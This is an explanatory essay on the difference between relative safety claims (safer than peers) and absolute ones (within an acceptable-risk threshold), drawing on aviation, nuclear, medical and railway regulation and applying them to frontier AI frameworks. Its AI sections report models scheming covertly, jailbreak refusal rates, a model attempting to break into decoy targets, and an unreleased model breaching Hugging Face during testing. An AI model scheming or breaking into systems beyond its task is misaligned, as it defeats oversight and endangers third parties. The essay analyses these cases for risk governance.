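# Relative and absolute safety claims: why being safer than peers is not the same as being safe enough

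## What relative and absolute safety claims say

A safety claim is a statement about how much risk a product, system or organisation carries. A relative claim compares that risk with someone else's, for example by stating that one airline crashes less often than another, or that one AI model refuses dangerous requests more often than its rivals. An absolute claim compares the risk with a limit and states that it is low enough, regardless of what anyone else does. Both kinds are common in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and other fields where technology can hurt people. They matter now for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are building such models in parallel, and outsiders can rank the companies much more easily than they can judge how dangerous any of them is.

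### Risk and exposure

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that write international safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. A safe product in this sense still carries some risk. The guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, so it advises committees to avoid the word where they can and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same way.

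Multiplication turns the definition into a quantity:

expected harm = failures per use × number of uses × harm per failure

Suppose a system fails harmfully once in a million uses, people use it a billion times a year, and each failure costs $500. The expected harm is 1,000 failures a year, costing $500,000. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to criminals who misuse AI. It multiplies the number of attempted attacks in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a successful attack.

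The number of uses is part of what risk analysts call exposure, which covers how often, how widely and with what powers people use a system, and so how many chances it has to fail. Anterola and colleagues give exposure its own multiplier. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a company's servers and lower for restricted access. It may exceed 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers.

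Exposure also explains why the same system can look harmless per use and dangerous per year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the chance that a given interaction causes harm is usually low, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. If a system fails once per million uses on average, a million independent uses carry a 63% chance of at least one failure. A per-use comparison can therefore make the system that does more harm each year look safer. If a new model fails a tenth as often per use as the old one but people use it twenty times as much, it does twice the harm per year.

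Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm, and residual risk is the risk that remains once they are in place. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, an approving authority compares the residual risk with its stated tolerance. Evaluators must record an upper bound on that risk or openly abstain, and may not silently count it as zero. The framework also counts harm from behaviour that meets every specification, because a system can pass all its tests and still hurt someone.

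### The two formulas

R is the residual risk of a system, T is the acceptable-risk threshold above which the activity may not go ahead, and B is the risk of the baseline the system is compared with. All three must refer to the same harm over the same period. Where the harm is a catastrophe of roughly fixed size, the probability alone can stand for the risk, as it does in the examples below.

An absolute claim has the form R ≤ T.

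A relative claim has the form R = k × B, with k below 1.

"Ten times safer" means k = 0.1. Substituting the second formula into the first gives k × B ≤ T, which is the only logical connection between the two claims. Someone who knows only k cannot tell whether R is below T. They also need to know B, or at least an upper limit on B, and k times that value must not exceed T.

Suppose a developer is ten times safer than a peer that has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. The developer's own risk is then 1%. If the threshold for being safe enough is 1 in 10,000, that is a hundred times the threshold, and the developer would have to be a thousand times safer than this peer for the absolute claim to be true. Now suppose nobody knows the peer's risk more precisely than that it is between 1 in 10,000 and 10%. The developer's risk is then between a tenth of the threshold and a hundred times the threshold,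 and a more precise estimate of how many times safer it is than the peer would do little to narrow that range.

Two imaginary airlines show the reverse. A regulator permits one fatal accident per million flights. The first airline has one per ten million and the second has one per two million. The second is five times as dangerous as the first, and it runs at half the permitted rate. A nervous traveller has a reason to book with the first; the regulator has no reason to ground the second. (Real limits take a different form. US aviation authorities cap the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.)

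Comparison alone is enough only when the baseline is itself within the threshold. If B ≤ T, any k below 1 keeps the new system within the threshold too. European transport regulation has a principle of this type, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. ISO/IEC's guide likewise lets evaluators compare a product with similar products. Such comparisons support an absolute claim only if somebody has already found the older system acceptable on grounds other than comparison.

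For frontier AI, the baseline is rarely so settled. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines that evaluators use or could use: human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses two broader categories. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The same model can add a good deal of risk relative to the first and almost none relative to the second, so a relative claim is incomplete unless it names its baseline.

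There is still good reason to make relative claims. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so their absolute probabilities are uncertain, but Williams and colleagues point out that a meaningful comparison is often possible. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in ordinary organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. The true outcomes of both the old and new processes may be delayed, expensive to collect or unknowable. An organisation can then learn something about k without knowing R or B.

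### Four combinations

Neither claim implies the other, so a system can be acceptable or unacceptable whether it is safer or less safe than its baseline. The table gives an illustrative pair of risks for each of the four combinations, with the threshold again at 1 in 10,000.

| | Acceptable (R ≤ T) | Not acceptable (R > T) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the baseline | System 1 in 200,000; baseline 1 in 20,000 | System 1 in 100; baseline 1 in 10 |
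| Less safe than the baseline | System 1 in 20,000; baseline 1 in 200,000 | System 1 in 10; baseline 1 in 100 |

Each column compares the same two systems, with the system and baseline swapped between rows. The swap changes whether the system is safer than the baseline, but not whether it is acceptably safe.

The upper right cell causes the most trouble in practice, because a developer that should not go ahead can still make a true and flattering claim. Two public judgements of Anthropic from 2026 show how relative and absolute claims can both apply to one company. In July the company again earned the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, and led in five of six domains. In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, signed a statement against the company's safety branding and announced it under the title *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*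 (2026). The first judgement is relative, while the second, whose title mentions no competitor, is absolute. Both can be true, so the first cannot be used to dispute the second. The index also does not directly measure k, since it grades companies on matters such as governance and risk assessment and does not estimate how often their systems do harm.

### Relative and absolute risk reduction in medicine

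Doctors use the same arithmetic when they read drug trials. Barratt, Wyer and colleagues (2004), in *Tips for learners of evidence-based medicine*, teach it with a hypothetical drug for heart attacks. Among high-risk patients, the drug lowers deaths within 30 days from 40% to 30%. The absolute risk reduction is the difference, 10 percentage points, and the relative risk reduction is that difference divided by the starting risk, or 25%. Among low-risk patients, the drug lowers deaths from 10% to 7.5%, so the relative reduction is still 25% but the absolute reduction is only 2.5 points. Doctors would have to treat 10 high-risk patients to prevent one death, compared with 40 low-risk patients. In the notation above, the relative reduction is 1 − k and the absolute reduction is B − R.

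Whether a risk reduction is given in relative or absolute terms affects what people decide. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* describes the same breast-cancer screening data both ways, as a 25% lower risk of dying of the disease (relative) and as one fewer death per 1,000 women (absolute). Systematic reviews cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* found that people given relative reductions perceive a larger effect and are more likely to choose the treatment.

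Barratt and colleagues also show why people need the absolute figures to make a decision. Pat and Dorothy are both 69 and have the same blood pressure, and a new drug would cut either woman's risk of stroke by a third. Pat's risk is about 1% a year, while Dorothy, who recently had a stroke, has a risk of about 10% a year. Over three years, the drug lowers Pat's risk by about one percentage point and Dorothy's by about ten. It also raises each woman's risk of severe stomach bleeding by 0.6 points, which is more than half the size of Pat's benefit but only a small fraction of Dorothy's.

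An absolute risk *reduction* still compares two states, so it is not an absolute safety claim. Even with the drug, three in ten of the high-risk patients die. The same distinction applies in AI research. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported a training method that cuts scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) classes this as risk reduction and notes that the remaining scheming may be part of the residual risk that the developer accepts. The relative reduction of more than 90% is impressive, but whether a remaining rate of just under 1% is tolerable depends on how often models face such situations and how much harm a single case can cause.

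### The counterfactual claim

When a new system runs alongside the existing ones, the question is how much risk it adds, rather than how its own risk compares with the baseline. This added risk, measured against a chosen baseline, is called marginal risk. Anterola and colleagues calculate it as expected harm with AI assistance minus expected harm without it.

The marginal risk from one developer can be small even when the total risk is enormous. In a reply to the online essay *marginal risk is bs*, a reader imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and each with a 10% chance of having made it trustworthy enough by then. The total chance of disaster is 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points.

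A counterfactual claim goes further and puts the marginal risk below zero, meaning that a developer's existence or actions reduce total risk in the world. This does not follow from being safer than one's peers. In the earlier example, the peer has a 10% risk and the developer 1%. If the two risks are independent and the peer carries on as before, the developer's arrival raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 10% to 10.9%. For the total to fall, the developer's presence has to bring the peer's own risk below about 9.1%, whether through better research, competitive pressure, influence on the law or some other route. A counterfactual claim therefore needs evidence about other people's behaviour. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses this in a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier company, according to the contents list in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic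 Risk Report*.

### Which decision each claim answers

Someone choosing between products that will be on the market either way needs a relative claim. The testing firm Artificial Analysis offers its safety index, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The index scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

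A regulator or company board deciding whether to go ahead at all needs an absolute claim. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) adds that a low risk figure may not be enough, because a small risk can still be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or on vulnerable users.

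The counterfactual claim is relevant to whether a developer's existence helps, which a founder, donor or prospective employee may want to know. The essay on marginal risk and its critics partly address different questions. The essay describes a biological laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% a year. It asks whether discovering a second, equally careless laboratory would make the first one's conduct acceptable, which it plainly would not. One reply objects that people who work at AI companies do not reason this way, but believe that their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. They may be right, and that would be a reason to want the company to exist, but the company would still need to establish whether R is below T for its next release.

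## How other industries set a level of acceptable risk

The threshold T in R ≤ T is a choice. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor or an aircraft will fail, but they cannot determine by measurement what failure rate is low enough. In older industries, regulators have usually set the limit at some fraction of the risks people already live with, then kept that number for decades. Most of the well-known absolute limits therefore began as comparisons with existing risks.

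### Reading the answer off what people tolerate

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, made this approach explicit in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr assumed that society has found, by trial and error, an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its established technologies, so an analyst could estimate that balance from accident statistics and economic data. Economists call this revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they do. Starr estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit per person in dollars for activities such as skiing, hunting, driving, flying and using electric power.

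Starr's figures suggested that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from activities others impose on them. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so a technology twice as useful could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. Starr then applied the method to nuclear power. He estimated that conventional electricity caused four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used that figure as a benchmark for nuclear plants.

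*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, disputes the method's assumption that people find the risks they tolerate acceptable. People may tolerate a risk because they do not know about it, cannot afford to avoid it or have no power to object. The method also treats existing arrangements as justified because they exist, and its totals hide cases where some people get the benefit while others bear the risk. Fischhoff and Slovic had already tested the assumption in a 1978 survey that asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies. Participants thought most of them should be safer.

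The book's deeper objection, which applies to every number in this section, is that people accept options, with all their costs, benefits and risks, rather than risks alone. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death may be acceptable in a surgical operation that has no alternative but unacceptable in a toy. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that no single level of risk is acceptable in all circumstances, and that neither historical comparison, formal analysis nor professional judgement can settle the matter alone. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) similarly argues that even for hazards with plentiful statistics, such as car accidents, data can guide policy only up to a point, after which someone has to use judgement.

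### The British limits and the duty to go further

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets a fixed limit on risk and can require further reductions below it. The scheme comes from a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, and HSE later extended it to other industries. It divides risk into three bands. As the consultancy Risktec describes them, risks in the top band are intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances, and risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable and need no further reduction. In the middle band, an activity may go ahead if its operator has reduced the risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

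HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives the boundaries as an individual's chance of death per year:

- 1 in 1,000 is the upper limit for workers.
- 1 in 10,000 is the upper limit for members of the public on whom an activity imposes a risk.
- 1 in 1,000,000 is the level below which a risk is broadly acceptable, for both groups.

The workers' limit is roughly the most risk that any large group of workers could be expected to tolerate for much of their working lives. The public limit is ten times lower because the public neither chose the risk nor is paid to take it. The lowest figure is tiny compared with the average person's chance of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

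The upper limit hardly affects most employers. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts the average British worker's chance of a fatal accident at work below 1 in 100,000 a year, less than a hundredth of the limit. The duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable constrains most employers more. Its meaning comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may stop reducing the risk only when that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to it.

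Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten workers, and a new valve would remove that risk for 20 years. On average, the valve would prevent 0.02 deaths. HSE valued preventing one death at £1 million in 2001, so this benefit is worth £20,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the owner could refuse to buy the valve if it cost £30,000. Under the ALARP duty, the owner would probably have to buy it, because £30,000 is not grossly more than £20,000.

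It is unclear how much disproportion counts as gross, and HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what the duty requires. The vagueness is meant to let the regulator set a goal and leave firms to find the best way to meet it. In practice, inspectors usually start from established good practice in the industry, so what competitors do affects what is expected of an employer. An employer that falls behind good practice will struggle to defend itself, but one that does better than its competitors must still ask whether it could reasonably do more.

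The numerical limits are also easy to misuse. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry relies widely on the 2001 document. The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to a worker's total yearly risk of death from the job. A company that applied it separately to 50 hazards on one site could expose each worker to a yearly risk of almost 5%, even though each hazard met the limit.

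### The American nuclear safety goals

In 1954 the US Congress required nuclear regulators to provide "adequate protection" of the public and left them to decide what that meant. For the next 25 years they judged reactors by engineering rules and did not say how much risk remained. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 changed this, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in August 2025. Several groups then proposed numbers for acceptable risk. Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, suggested an upper bound of 1 death per 10,000 people a year, about equal to the routine risks of daily life. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, proposed a limit ten times stricter.

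The Commission adopted its own goals in 1986. In words, they require that a plant's neighbours bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and that the risk to society be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing means. Two numerical objectives accompany them:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
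- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these percentages into limits of 1 in 2 million a year for early death and 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer. These figures imply background risks of about 1 in 2,000 a year for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 a year for fatal cancer. The background risks come from mortality statistics, but the Commission chose the 0.1% by judgement. It thought 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and added that a risk above that level would not necessarily be significant.

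Calculating deaths requires assumptions about how radiation spreads and whether people evacuate, so engineers usually check the likelihood of events inside the plant instead. The benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe damage to the reactor core and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. A reactor that just meets the first benchmark also meets the second if the containment building, the last barrier around the reactor, fails in no more than one core-damage accident in ten. These figures apply to each reactor, so the total risk also depends on how many reactors are operating. A hundred reactors that only just met the core-damage benchmark would together have about one such accident a century, and four hundred would have about one every 25 years.

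Substitute measures can also be much stricter than the goal they stand for. In 1986 the Commission suggested a further guideline of 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year for any large release. Its staff spent years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any workable definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop working on it.

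In 1990 the Commission told its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998), but it decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. A plant gets its licence by complying with the regulations, and the goals help the Commission judge whether those regulations are strict enough. The goals exclude sabotage, because the Commission saw no basis for measuring its risk, and they set no objective for contaminated land, although Chernobyl showed how serious such contamination can be.

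As of the 2025 history, the policy statement had not changed since 1986. However, a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise all its regulations, according to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. A new licensing route for reactors, known as Part 53, followed in 2026. It keeps a fixed dose limit of 25 rem over two hours at the site boundary for a standard set of accidents, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. For other accidents, applicants propose both the overall measures of risk and the levels to meet, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*.

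In July 2026 the NRC also proposed to drop the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP. The maximum doses would stay the same, and facilities would have to take stronger precautions as workers' doses approached them. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "removing the ambiguity" without lowering the standard (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The agency also argues that the limits are far below the doses associated with health effects. However, Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the proposal keeps the existing scientific model of radiation risk, in which the chance of cancer rises with dose. Under that model, a dose just below the limit is worse than one far below it, and without the old rule a facility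 could let doses rise and still comply.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The aviation figure is the best documented of these numbers, though it began as a rough estimate. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, traces it to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They reasoned that all system faults together in a new design should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

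Nobody could check that total without analysing every system on the aircraft at once. To make the task manageable, the regulators assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred distinct failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The accident rate came from experience, the 10% was a rough estimate, and the figure of a hundred failures was a convenient assumption. If an aircraft had a thousand such failures, each exactly at the limit, system faults alone would produce one severe accident per million hours, the same rate that all causes together had produced before.

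The same guidance allows more frequent failures where the consequences are milder:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
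| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The scheme depends on putting each failure in the right row, and this went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA also warns against relying on the calculated probability alone. No single failure, however improbable, may lead to catastrophe, except in very narrow circumstances. A favourable calculation does not count if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency adds that the figures are not targets for the accident rate. Its August 2024 revision added the "hazardous" class, in line with European rules. It kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, which is a better justification than the original arithmetic.

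A limit per flight hour does not become stricter as people fly more. If each of the hundred failures occurred exactly as often as its limit allows, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would lose about one aircraft a year to system faults, and a fleet flying ten times as many hours would lose about ten.

### When a comparison can serve as the limit

Some railway standards, including GAMAB, the French rule mentioned in section 1, compare a new system with an existing one instead of using a fixed number. GAMAB compares overall safety, which gives designers some freedom. For example, a driverless metro may injure slightly more passengers at its doors if it prevents enough collisions to compensate. Once the new system is running, it can become the comparison for the next one, so improvements tend to accumulate.

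The German rule of minimum endogenous mortality compares the risk of death from a new technology with the risk people already face in ordinary life. "Endogenous" deaths include those connected with transport, machines and sport, but not those from illness or congenital conditions. EN 50126, the European railway safety standard, uses the rate for people aged 5 to 15, the age group least likely to die, and puts it at 2 in 10,000 a year. Because people use many technical systems at once, a new system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year. Although this limit was derived from a comparison, it is absolute, and it has stayed in place even though deaths in this age group have since fallen well below the original rate in western Europe.

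Such rules work as absolute standards because their baseline is already known to be within the threshold, which a comparison alone does not establish. Somebody must have measured the baseline's risk, however familiar the system is. Railways carry enough passengers for their accident rates to be known, and the American nuclear goals are based on national death statistics.

The public must also have accepted the baseline, in a stronger sense than the mere toleration that Fischhoff and colleagues criticised. Under EU railway rules, the older system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. The two systems must also have similar functions and run in similar conditions, which becomes harder to achieve as technology changes. Van Veen (2014) argued in *Is it safe enough?* that railways were adopting many new and complex techniques, and that accident risk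 grows almost exponentially with complexity. An old signalling system may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of a new one.

The baseline must also stay fixed or move only towards greater safety. If each generation of a product only has to be "about as safe" as the last, and each is actually 10% more dangerous, the risk more than doubles in eight generations, even though each comparison looks harmless. The European Commission tried to prevent this by basing its first railway safety targets on existing performance, so that safety would not decline in any member state. But a target based on each country's own record gives passengers a weaker guarantee in countries with more accidents.

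Finally, someone other than the developer has to choose the baseline, because a manufacturer that can choose freely will be tempted to pick its most dangerous rival. Regulators chose the comparisons behind the nuclear goals, such as the national cancer rate, which reactor builders don't control. Part 53 loosens this condition somewhat by letting applicants propose the measures the NRC will use to judge them, but the NRC still has to accept the proposal.

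### When one accident could kill many people

The limits described so far mostly protect individuals. They treat a hundred accidents that kill one person each the same as one accident that kills a hundred. Many regulators consider the large accident worse. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, a figure based on a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. An accident that kills 50 people at that frequency causes an average of one death a century. But if 10,000 people lived near a plant and each faced the public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, one of them would die every year on average, and the plant could still fall within the tolerable band.

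Analysts often draw these limits as a line on a graph, with the number of deaths on one axis and the permitted frequency on the other. If an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, the regulator is treating all deaths alike, because the average number of deaths stays the same. Dutch guidance for hazardous plants long used a steeper line, which required an accident with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times rarer. An American advisory committee proposed a gentler version in 1980, which raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as almost 4,000 deaths.

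The NRC left that weighting out of its 1986 objectives. The advisory committee had pointed out a year earlier that the cancer objective protects individuals but doesn't account for how many people an accident would affect. A reactor near a city and one in a thinly populated area can therefore both meet the objective, even if an accident near the city would kill far more people.

Economists disagree about whether extra strictness makes sense. Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk Within Reason* (1990) that society overreacts to rare, conspicuous risks and spends too little on ordinary ones such as driving and diet. Linnerooth-Bayer examines that charge in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* and notes that most premature deaths do not occur in disasters. Money spent on preventing one spectacular accident might have saved more lives if spent on road safety.

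Avoiding large accidents can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney identified in 1980. Suppose one policy will certainly kill a particular person, while another has a 50% chance of killing both that person and a neighbour and a 50% chance of killing nobody. Each policy causes one death on average. The second is fairer because it spreads the risk equally, but only it can kill two people. A regulator that always avoids the larger accident will therefore sometimes have to concentrate the risk on a few people.

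Disasters also do harm that death counts miss. In 1986 the NRC noted that severe core damage can undermine public confidence and destabilise the industry, apart from its effects on health. A catastrophe can also overwhelm hospitals or empty a town, which a hundred scattered accidents would not. These are good reasons for a stricter limit on large accidents, but they do not justify any particular slope for how the limit tightens as the number of deaths rises. The wide differences between the British, Dutch and American approaches suggest that nobody has derived one.

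### Risk without consent

An annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 sounds negligible to each person, but in a country of 60 million, a limit set at that level permits 60 deaths a year from a single source, and none of the people who die will have agreed to the risk. Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, argues that experts should not settle such questions on the public's behalf, and calls for reforms that give affected people a say. On this view, a risk being small does not justify imposing it on people without their consent.

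The usual objection to a strict requirement of consent is that it would forbid almost everything. Every car journey puts strangers at some risk, and if each of them had a veto, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested a less demanding test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers and pedestrians endanger one another, but most of them also benefit from roads. The test is much harder to pass for a factory that endangers the people living next to it while its profits go to shareholders far away.

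British practice partly meets the objection. Its risk limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and the ALARP duty means that people should not have to bear a risk merely because removing it would be inconvenient. The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of fairness, even when nobody can quantify them. People still do not consent individually, but a public body sets the limit openly, has to give reasons, and can change it if the people exposed persuade their government that it is too high. A company that sets the limit for its own product cannot offer this substitute for consent, even if it picks the same number.

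## What counts as acceptable risk in frontier AI

As of late 2026, no regulator has set a numerical limit on the risk from a frontier AI model. Developers write their own standards in frontier safety frameworks, which list the risks a company tracks and the safeguards it requires at each point. The law mostly holds developers to what they wrote. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. It is unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). These standards are absolute in form, because a developer has to meet them whatever its competitors do. However, most of them describe what a model can do without specifying how much harm is acceptable.

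### How a capability threshold stands in for risk

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached it, the developer must have those safeguards in place before going further. In the formula R ≤ T, the test results stand in for R and the threshold for T.

According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, without human guidance, the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

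Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. All 20 were disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

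That rating required protection against criminals using the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. In tests with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and left decoy targets within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI added automatic monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

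The final judgement is an absolute claim, but the published figures behind it are mostly relative. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, compared with 41% for the older model, so the ratio k is about 0.2. Other layers of protection would stop some of the requests that Astra failed to refuse. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

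Suppose criminals make a million serious attempts a year to misuse a model, and one in 10,000 of the attempts that get past the safeguards ends in severe harm. Safeguards that stop 99.9% of attempts let 1,000 through, so severe harm happens about once in ten years. With safeguards that stop 99%, it happens about once a year. Either set of safeguards could meet the requirements of a framework that calls for "sufficient" safeguards but gives no figure for acceptable risk. The framework's threshold also stays the same whether a hundred testers or a hundred million customers use the model.

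Some developers define severe harm numerically. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, sets a much lower threshold, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Neither definition includes a maximum acceptable probability.

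The thresholds also differ from one company to the next. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds that developers had published for cyberattacks and found no set that everyone accepts. The table paraphrases four of these thresholds.

| Developer | A model reaches the threshold if it... |
|---|---|
| Google | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
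| Amazon | enables a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Magic | makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure (one of several conditions) |
| Meta | finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, at far lower cost |

Google's threshold for cyberattacks refers to expected harm but does not quantify it. Magic's threshold is a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. This is a relative measure, and its effect on total harm depends on how many attackers the earlier cost had deterred. At the time of the comparison, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk of cyberattacks but had no threshold for it.

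An absolute threshold can also include a comparison. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is at least fixed. If the company compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every dangerous release would let later models give more help without reaching the tier.

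Developers have a practical reason to work this way. They can test a model's abilities before release, whereas the harm it does in a year depends on future users, attackers and defences. But the method fails if the developer misjudges those abilities. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In August, the company announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building.

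### Undefined words in the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed review of these policies. They assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations and the reasons for the score.

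On one view, a good framework first states the most risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then sets how strong the safeguards must be for each warning sign in an AI model, and uses a risk model to show that safeguards of that strength keep the remaining risk within the limit. If the safeguards fall short, the company stops development or deployment.

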